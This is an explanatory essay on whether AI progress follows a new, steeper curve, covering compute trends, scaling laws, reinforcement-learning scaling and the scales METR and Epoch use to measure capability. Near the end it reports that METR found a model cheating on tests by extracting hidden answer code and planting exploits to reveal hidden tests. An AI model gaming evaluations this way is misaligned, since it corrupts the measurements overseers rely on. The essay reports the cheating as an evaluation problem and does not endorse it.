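At the rate in the top row, training compute would have grown about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, the period in which Moravec saw no growth in computing power. Both could be right, because training compute is speed multiplied by running time, and a researcher with a personal workstation can leave it running for a month. A month-long run uses about 43,000 times as much compute as a one-minute run on a machine of the same speed. Moravec was also describing ordinary AI programs, many of which did not learn from data, whereas Sevilla and colleagues chose outstanding systems that did. Their 19 systems span 58 years, or about one every three years, so a straight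 line fitted to them is weak evidence of whether growth stalled partway through.

The change around 2010 is much clearer. The doubling time fell from 21 months to 5.7, which raised annual growth from about 50 per cent to more than 300 per cent. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 from the history of the field rather than by statistical estimation, because by then researchers were already training large models on GPUs and deep neural networks were producing competitive results. Moving the break to 2012 barely changes the doubling times, which are then 19.6 months before it and 5.7 after. The trend became steeper without a sudden jump in level.

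The evidence for a separate large-scale trend is weaker. In late 2015, companies began to train a few systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Sevilla and colleagues picked out these systems by eye, then found a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. Other thresholds gave doubling times of 10 to 12 months. All the systems could also belong to a single trend, with compute doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and every five months after that. Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends, partly because they thought a sharp rise in funding explained the large systems. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, cost $35 million by one estimate. These expensive projects also help to explain why OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found a doubling time of only 3.4 months, since its data stopped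 soon after they began.

Later estimates mostly extend the trend that began in 2010. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) found that compute grew at that rate from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every five to six months. Genewein and colleagues estimate a similar rate, fourfold growth per year. The slower large-scale trend did not last. If the largest runs had kept doubling every ten months, those of mid-2025 would have needed somewhat more than 10²⁵ operations, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

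The most recent points are also the least certain. Sevilla and colleagues, who could often work from published details, thought most of their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute. Developers of leading closed models now commonly keep such figures secret, so outsiders have to infer them from reports about chips, data centres and training time. Training compute has also become harder to define. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the newer model probably took less, because OpenAI was getting better returns from the later stages of training than from a larger initial run. A chart of final training runs also leaves out failed runs, experiments and the computing power a model uses to answer questions.

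Training compute therefore shows a trend break around 2010, from one exponential to a much steeper one, with little sign that it has steepened again since. The new rate doesn't come mainly from better chips. If price-performance improves by about a third each year and training compute quadruples, the remaining factor of three has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from spending more to run more chips for longer. If spending tripled every year, a company that started with a $100 million training run would need $24 billion for one five years later. Unless revenue grows at a comparable pace, or hardware improves much faster, growth in training compute has to slow at some point.

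### What people could see

AI's visible achievements have no common unit, so their growth rate is harder to measure. Chess comes closest to having one, since a single rating scale covers both people and programs. Moravec's chart of computer chess ratings rises steadily from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess was also the main exception to the plateau in computing power that he describes. IBM, Control Data, Cray and other companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and over those forty years the number of move sequences a program could examine rose ten-million-fold. Results kept improving in the one well-measured field where computing power kept growing, which supports Moravec's view that hardware held back the rest of AI, although chess suits brute-force search unusually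 well.

Elsewhere, people saw decades of disappointment and then a burst of success. In the 1990s, programs learned to read unfamiliar typefaces and take dictation, robots drove across the country, and a theorem prover called EQP solved an algebra problem that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years. In Moravec's account, each task becomes possible once computers reach a certain power, so success can arrive suddenly in one task after another while hardware improves smoothly. For example, a computer with 1 MIPS could track a white line, but following a road took about 100 MIPS. By the 1990s, however, many of these programs were also learning from examples instead of following rules written by programmers, so it is difficult to say how much of the burst was due to faster machines.

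The most commonly cited break came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues argue that researchers had already made much of the underlying progress. Networks about as deep as AlexNet existed by 2010, and deep networks had set records in recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs before the contest. Leading speech-recognition groups had also become convinced that deep learning would bring major advances in their field. To people outside these fields, several years of progress seemed sudden.

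Effects on the economy can take even longer to appear. Nordhaus calculated that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 per cent of the capital stock in 1945 and only 2.3 per cent in 2000. Because their share was so small, even extremely rapid improvement added little to overall growth. He concluded that computing became important to the wider economy only late in the twentieth century, some fifty years after its cost began to fall sharply.

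## What do scaling laws say about the shape of the curve?

Training compute has roughly quadrupled every year since 2010, but compute is only an input. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error to its size, data or compute. The best-established laws describe smooth improvement with diminishing returns, which doesn't produce a hockey stick by itself. The argument for a new curve therefore depends on reinforcement learning, a newer kind of training that AI companies began to scale up in 2024.

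### What ten times more compute buys

During pretraining, a language model goes through a huge amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its error, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave that token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

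Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known formula for this loss, using more than 400 models. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the same DeepMind team trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms, the reducible error, shrink as the model and its data grow. The published fit, reprinted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), has A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

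Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute. A developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by finding the N at which the loss stops falling. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). With ten times the compute, the developer should make the model 2.8 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Both reducible terms then shrink in proportion to

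C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the remaining reducible error, because 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70.

| Compute | Reducible error left | Removed by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 49 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 10 |

With the published Chinchilla coefficients, halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute. Those coefficients were slightly wrong, however. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from one of the original charts and found that the coefficients fit it poorly. The paper's own fit has exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. Returns still diminish under this fit, but they are somewhat better: ten times more compute removes about 34 per cent of the reducible error, and halving it takes about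 50 times the compute.

If compute keeps quadrupling every year, the published exponents imply that the reducible error falls by about 19 per cent a year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Better algorithms make the line steeper, but it stays straight. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the error falls by about 30 per cent a year. A lasting acceleration in compute, like the one around 2010, would suddenly make the line steeper, but the cause would be the extra spending on chips. The formula also has no feedback, because a lower error this year does not increase next year's compute.

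Loss is not the same as ability, though. Benchmark scores can jump while loss declines smoothly, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute produces linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between.

### Forecasting a larger run

Scaling laws are useful because a developer can fit them to small training runs and forecast the result of a much larger one. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most famous example. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used this curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from that run. The actual loss, measured on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data, almost exactly matched the forecast. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for this,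 but a successful extrapolation over four orders of magnitude is impressive.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecasts worked for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

Other extrapolations have gone less well. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that led developers to build very large models and train them on too little text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the mistake came from extrapolating from the early part of training. The Chinchilla law corrected this. But when *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, tested the law on runs larger than those used to fit it, the predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute widened. OpenAI's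 more successful extrapolation may have been easier because it followed one training method along a single path, while the Chinchilla formula has to cover every combination of model size and data.

Test scores are harder to forecast than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a more regular pattern in a narrower setting. They trained small models on records of human chess games and tested them on chess puzzles. For a given budget, the mix of model size and training data that gave the lowest loss was also close to the best mix for solving puzzles. Chess is a single skill, and the training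 data closely matched the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well loss predicts performance in fields such as law or biology.

### Breaks that earlier data cannot reveal

Even a scaling law that has held over many orders of magnitude may change slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

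y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

where y is the error and x is compute, data or model size. The break happens around x = d. The number f sets how gradual it is, and c₁ sets how much the slope changes. When x is far below d, the last bracket is almost exactly 1, and an ordinary power law with exponent c₀ remains. Far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁.

Suppose c₁ = 0.5 and f = 0.2, which makes the break fairly sharp. At a tenth of d, the break changes the reducible error by about one part in a million, which no experiment could detect. At ten times d, that error is less than a third of its value on the old line. A more gradual break gives some warning. With f = 1, the error at a tenth of d is about 5 per cent below the old line, which careful measurements might pick up.

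So a long straight line in past data can neither rule out a sudden improvement nor support a forecast of one. If c₁ is negative, the same formula describes progress that slows down. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes a reversal on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

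More flexible formulas help once a break has begun to appear in the data. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents one that accurately extrapolates how a system learns to play video games and how a model's error rate on a mathematics contest changes as it writes longer chains of reasoning. But both tests used results that other researchers had already published, so they show that the formula can reproduce data left out of the fit. Forecasting unseen results is harder because researchers must choose the formula without knowing the answer.

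### Reinforcement learning as a new curve

Developers train reasoning models with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful responses more likely. OpenAI trained o1 to reason in steps this way.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that reinforcement learning had put AI at the start of a new curve. To illustrate ordinary scaling, he imagined that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Better algorithms and chips shift this curve, so if efficiency doubles, the 40 per cent model costs $5 million. He guessed that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year. Occasionally, developers also find something new to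 scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 they turned to reinforcement learning. Companies were spending so little on it that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and they were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions or billions.

The early evidence fits the S-curve version of the claim that AI has entered a new phase. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 did far better than GPT-4o on science questions and competition mathematics without using much more training compute. Four months later OpenAI released o3, which had used ten times as much compute as o1 for reinforcement learning. Few developers publish such figures, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 cost about $1 million, or 20 per cent of the cost of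 pretraining. For a comparable Nvidia model, the share was under 1 per cent.

Reinforcement-learning compute can grow quickly from a low base, but only for a while. Suppose that every tenfold increase in this compute adds the same number of points to a test score, which is roughly what OpenAI's charts show. If the compute grows tenfold every four months, the score rises by three of these steps a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, it can grow no faster than the budget itself. If the budget grows fourfold a year, the score rises by only 0.6 of a step a year, a fifth of the earlier pace, even though the scaling law has not changed. In 2025 Epoch AI thought this slowdown might come within about a year.

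A new kind of training can therefore produce hockey-stick growth, and the timing is consistent with the measured speed-up in AI capability since 2024. But the steep part ends once spending on the new method catches up with spending on the old one, unless further improvements keep it going.

### How far the new curve runs

The most careful test of the curve's shape comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, and fitted this formula:

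R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. R forms an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters closely predicted its scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted scores up to 45,000. These forecasts extended the data only two- or threefold, compared with ten-thousandfold for GPT-4's loss. The main test problems also came from the same collection of mathematics problems as the training set.

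With Khatri and colleagues' preferred method, B was about 2 in one set of experiments. For one model with one set of problems, the formula then puts the climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the possible gain within a ninefold increase in compute. But more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and longer chains of reasoning raised it too. The larger model, with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, outperformed the smaller one. Long-run progress would therefore depend more on moving to higher curves, through better methods and larger models, than on continuing along any one of them.

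In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord examined how much compute each gain required. When OpenAI launched o1, it published charts of the model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, which the model uses while answering, raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. The reinforcement-learning curve was half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take ten thousand times the reinforcement-learning compute. o3's training curve is roughly consistent with this.

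Ord also made what he called an educated guess about how reinforcement learning compares with pretraining. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times more pretraining compute. He estimates that a similar jump through reinforcement learning would take about a million times more compute for that stage. When reinforcement learning used little compute, a tenfold increase in it might raise total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before scaling reinforcement learning required large increases in total compute.

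He also argues that much of the benefit comes from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. In one comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model's chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the earlier model's answers.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence for the ten-thousandfold figure is thin, because it comes from a few points on OpenAI's charts. Better algorithms can also steepen the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their method improved more than twice as steeply as the older GRPO, although with much less compute than o1 or o3 used. Because the gains are logarithmic, doubling the slope would cut the increase in compute needed for Ord's 20-to-80 climb from ten thousandfold to a hundredfold. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls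 by very roughly five to ten times a year. Ord's figure is best treated as a rough measure of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025. Still, neither a steeper slope nor falling costs remove the diminishing returns, since each equal gain still requires multiplying the compute.

Results from 2026 mostly show the same pattern. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's score on training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning steps, and that the model also improved smoothly on problems it had not trained on. Meta is describing its own product and gives no compute figures for the reinforcement-learning stage.

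Shen and colleagues found similar straight lines in their chess models. Models pretrained on more games had steeper lines, meaning they gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A mathematics model with a billion parameters behaved the same way. So reinforcement learning doesn't replace the older curve, and weak pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can add. This gives some support to the formula of Ge and colleagues, which multiplies base ability by reasoning ability instead of adding them.

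These straight lines don't show where the ceiling is, and Shen and colleagues say that nobody can estimate it reliably without training long enough to approach it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. After 200 training steps, they fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the scores, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were most reliable for mathematics and average scores, and less reliable for coding and planning.

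## How far does the choice of measure decide the shape?

No model can answer more than 100 per cent of the questions on a test, so an S-curve must eventually fit test scores better than a straight line does. A percentage therefore can't show hyperbolic growth, or even exponential growth for long, however fast the models improve. Suppose that a model's ability rises by one unit every year and that its score is a logistic function of ability. In successive years it might score 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent. Progress would appear to speed up and then slow down, even though ability rose at the same pace throughout.

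Scores near the bottom of the scale are also hard to interpret. A model that fails every question on a difficult test may still be able to do a lot, so going from 1 to 2 per cent doesn't mean that its ability has doubled. Researchers have to combine many tests into a single scale to follow progress for longer than one test stays useful. The two best-known attempts are the time horizon, measured in hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On linear axes, the index has risen in roughly a straight line while time horizons have curved upward, although both cover much the same models.

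### When nearly right counts as wrong

A scoring rule can also create a sudden jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller language models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from strict scoring.

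To reproduce their point, suppose a task takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the result.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A chart of the right-hand column would show a hockey stick, while a chart of the left-hand column would show a gentle climb. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, the sharp jumps became smooth curves. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks just by using a stricter scoring rule.

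Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. Someone who needs a correct total gains little from one with nine of its ten digits right, so the jump in usefulness is real, but it isn't evidence that models had begun to improve faster.

### How METR turns test results into hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. The January 2026 version of its test suite has 228 tasks: 66 software actions that take seconds, 157 longer problems, many in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five research-engineering projects. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length.

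The AI model then tries each task, usually eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. As METR explains in an analysis of its own method, it fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. That curve is equivalent to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and h and β are numbers that the fit has to find. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β).

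Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On an earlier suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The model would therefore complete 40% of tasks that take a person nine and a half hours. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can work unattended, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

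The exponential in METR's chart comes mostly from the spread of task lengths, which run from one second to more than 20 hours. Nearly the same data form a straight line when plotted as percentage points of overall score. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, calculates that each doubling of a model's time horizon corresponds to about six extra percentage points in its overall score. Shashwat Goel, in *How to game the METR plot*, recovered METR's trend from overall accuracy alone and suspected that the logistic curve produced it almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same trend, and that it arises because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and overall scores have risen at a roughly constant rate.

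### Why the capabilities index has no natural unit

Epoch AI doesn't use human times to build its index. It infers how hard each benchmark is from the scores themselves, with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Lewis gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If α is 1, a model that scores 88 per cent is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27 per cent is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. The fit finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together. Two models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test, as long as a chain of overlapping tests connects them. The index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models,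 and a typical model has results on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

Multiplying every C and D by ten and dividing every α by ten leaves the formula's predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding 100 to every C and D. Epoch therefore had to choose a zero and a unit for the index. It has since changed them, so GPT-5, which scored 2.7 on the first version, now scores 150. A percentage rise in the index is meaningless because it depends on where Epoch put zero.

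Relabelling of this kind does not change the relative sizes of the gaps between models. But those sizes also depend on the choice of a logistic curve, which the data barely constrain. When Epoch replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, both versions explained between 86 and 87 per cent of the variation in scores. Lewis thinks the choice of curve affects details more than the overall picture. He is more worried that people design new benchmarks to separate the newest models, so the measure changes along with the models.

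### Lewis's argument against "exponential"

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps, and a ratio scale, such as kelvin, has a true zero too. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as a rise from 100°C to 120°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Saying that something is growing exponentially requires a ratio scale.

Lewis, whose essay appeared in August 2026, argues that AI capability has no such scale, or even one with equal steps. Some measures have good units, but they measure something other than capability. A language model's loss properly measures prediction error, and reaction time properly measures speed, but nobody thinks a person who reacts twice as fast is twice as intelligent. Ratings from head-to-head contests can measure the odds of winning, but the best chess programs essentially never lose to people, and that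 doesn't obviously make them infinitely better at chess.

He makes the same objection to time horizons. He argues that the time a person needs rises exponentially with the difficulty of a task, and that a more able person is faster by a constant factor. Studies of how long people take on tests broadly support him, because completion times vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code. If he is right, steady, linear growth in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons.

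Lewis also points out that if hours are units of capability, a single version upgrade added more capability than AI had gained in its entire history up to then. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes on the current suite, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. He finds this absurd, and most users would probably agree. But whenever a quantity more than doubles in one step, the increase is larger than the previous total. If a training run uses four times as much compute as the one before, the increase is three times the size of the earlier run, yet nobody doubts that arithmetic operations are real units. The comparison shows that hours don't match our impressions of ability, but it doesn't show that the impressions are the better guide.

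The most important part of Lewis's argument concerns 2024, when both measures appear to bend upward. A long task is a series of short ones, so a small gain in reliability on each step produces a large gain in score, as in the table of ten-step tasks. METR's suite moves from tiny actions to longer tasks at about 25 per cent of the total score, which is where the time-horizon trend steepens. The benchmarks in Epoch's index have also changed. Those released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones, on average, and many test the step-by-step reasoning that new models had just learned. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since Epoch's method may have corrected for the change in benchmarks correctly.

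### What survives a change of scale

If all we know about a measure is that better models score higher, the measure is ordinal, and we may stretch or squeeze its scale in any way that keeps the order. Doing so can turn any steadily rising curve into any other. For example, a logarithmic axis turns an exponential into a straight line, and plotting z = 10 − 1/y turns the hyperbola y = 1/(10 − t) into the straight line z = t. A chart of an ordinal measure therefore can't show whether capability itself is growing linearly, exponentially or hyperbolically, and "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning.

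Stretching or compressing parts of a scale does not change which model leads, when a model first passed a given level, or how many months one company trails another. Some comparisons of speed are also unaffected. If one company needs two years to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of o1 and another needs one, the second is faster on any scale. But a claim that progress has accelerated compares different parts of the scale, such as the climb before 2024 and the climb after it, so it requires each point to represent the same amount of progress throughout.

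Sharp corners are a partial exception, because a smooth change of scale can't add or remove one. A sudden break can be explained away only if the scale itself has a kink at the level where the break appears. Lewis proposes such a kink, and slower developers could provide a test of it. If the kink explains the break, their models should appear to speed up whenever they reach that level. If the whole field changed pace in 2024, their models should speed up then, whatever level they had reached. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because a slower developer might adopt reasoning training at about the same level.

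None of this applies to quantities with their own units, such as spending on chips, where a doubling means twice as much money. Lewis considers money the least bad measure of AI for this reason, although prices and revenue also depend on competition and on how quickly customers adopt a product.

### The case for counting in hours

Hours are also units of this kind. Employers pay for labour by the hour, zero hours is a true zero, and two hours of work are twice as much as one. The length of the tasks in METR's suite that models can complete has grown exponentially. That is a claim about hours, so it holds even if ability has no scale.

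One of the measure's main authors defended it in a note for METR and listed its many limits. He regards each model's figure as very imprecise, but the figures span several orders of magnitude, so even a twofold error hardly changes the long-run slope. A constant bias matters even less. If METR had hired testers who worked twice as fast, every time horizon would be half as long and the doubling time would be the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope, and he concedes that the times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates.

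In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, someone who helped to build the suite gave a reason why hours should grow exponentially with difficulty. We naturally think of a harder task as several easier ones. Getting groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. If each level of complexity contains three tasks from the level below, the time triples with every level. This argument explains the shape of METR's chart, but it also supports most of Lewis's case, because progress measured in levels of complexity would be a straight line.

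It is much less certain how well the time horizons on the chart apply to other work. Time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that automatic scoring keeps METR's tasks unrealistic, with few chances to do lasting damage and no other agents involved. He also objects that the human testers were a small and biased sample. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents succeeded only 46 per cent of the time on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours. Even where the time horizons are accurate, the METR commenter guessed that doubling them might speed up long tasks by only about 1.2 times, because people intervene half as often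 but have more to sort out each time.

### Where the measurement runs out

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Goel counted only 14 tasks in the original suite that last between one and four hours, the range in which nearly all the frontier progress of 2025 took place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed roughly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon came out at 59 minutes because its failures on all six tasks lasting two to four hours lowered the curve.

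In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none takes longer than 30 hours. A month later, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this left METR without a firm upper limit for its estimate, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its software that penalised steep curves and so made all the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less, so the error had exaggerated recent growth. METR then tried other defensible changes to the analysis. The table shows how some of them affect the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6.

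| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Allowance for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same allowance | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR's allowance for errors in task length is very uncertain. METR makes it because the longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be the ones whose length it has overestimated. Oddly, a model that did better on short, easy tasks would get a lower time horizon, because fewer failures on those tasks produce a steeper curve that crosses 50 per cent sooner. So near the edge of the suite, the measure doesn't reliably even rank models in the right order.

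The worst case so far came in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and elsewhere it put exploits in its submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Counting these attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but that removes all the data on several long tasks, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

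METR considers none of these figures robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, the result can't also count as independent support for the trend.

METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but they depend on human judgement. Readers can also learn as little about the rate of progress from a score of zero as from a perfect score.

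## What evidence would show that a new curve has begun?

A chart of AI progress can steepen for several reasons, most of which don't mean that a new curve has begun. The table lists tests for a new curve, each with the alternative explanation it would rule out.

| Test | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The faster rate lasts over several models | One jump, after which the old pace resumes |
| Measures built on different tasks agree | A quirk of one set of tests |
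| Faster growth in compute or spending does not explain it | More input into the same old curve |
| The break date comes from outside the data, or the test allows for the search | A corner that chance would have produced somewhere |
| The curve predicts results that arrive later | A formula flexible enough to fit anything |
| For hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before | An exponential that has become steeper once |

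### One line or two

The usual way to look for a break is to fit a straight line, then a line with one bend, and ask whether the bend improves the fit by more than luck would. The bent line is

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − T)

Here y is the measure, on a scale where steady progress is a straight line, such as the logarithm of a time horizon. The slope is b before the bend at date T and b + c after it, so if c is zero, the slope has not changed.

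This formula has no term for a sudden jump in level, so a single big jump near the end of the record will tilt the second segment upward and look like a faster rate. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show one step up at Claude Mythos, with the old pace before and after it. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule that out. An analyst can test for a jump by adding a term for it and seeing whether c stays above zero.

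If T is known in advance, *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) recommends a Chow test. For the bent line above, with n results, it compares the squared errors of the straight line, S₁, with those of the bent line, S₂:

F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂/(n − 3))

A large F statistic means that a trend with a bend fits the data much better than one without. The date of the bend counts as known in advance only if it comes from something other than the curve, such as the release of the first reasoning model. Someone who tests a date because the chart shows a corner there has already searched the data by eye.

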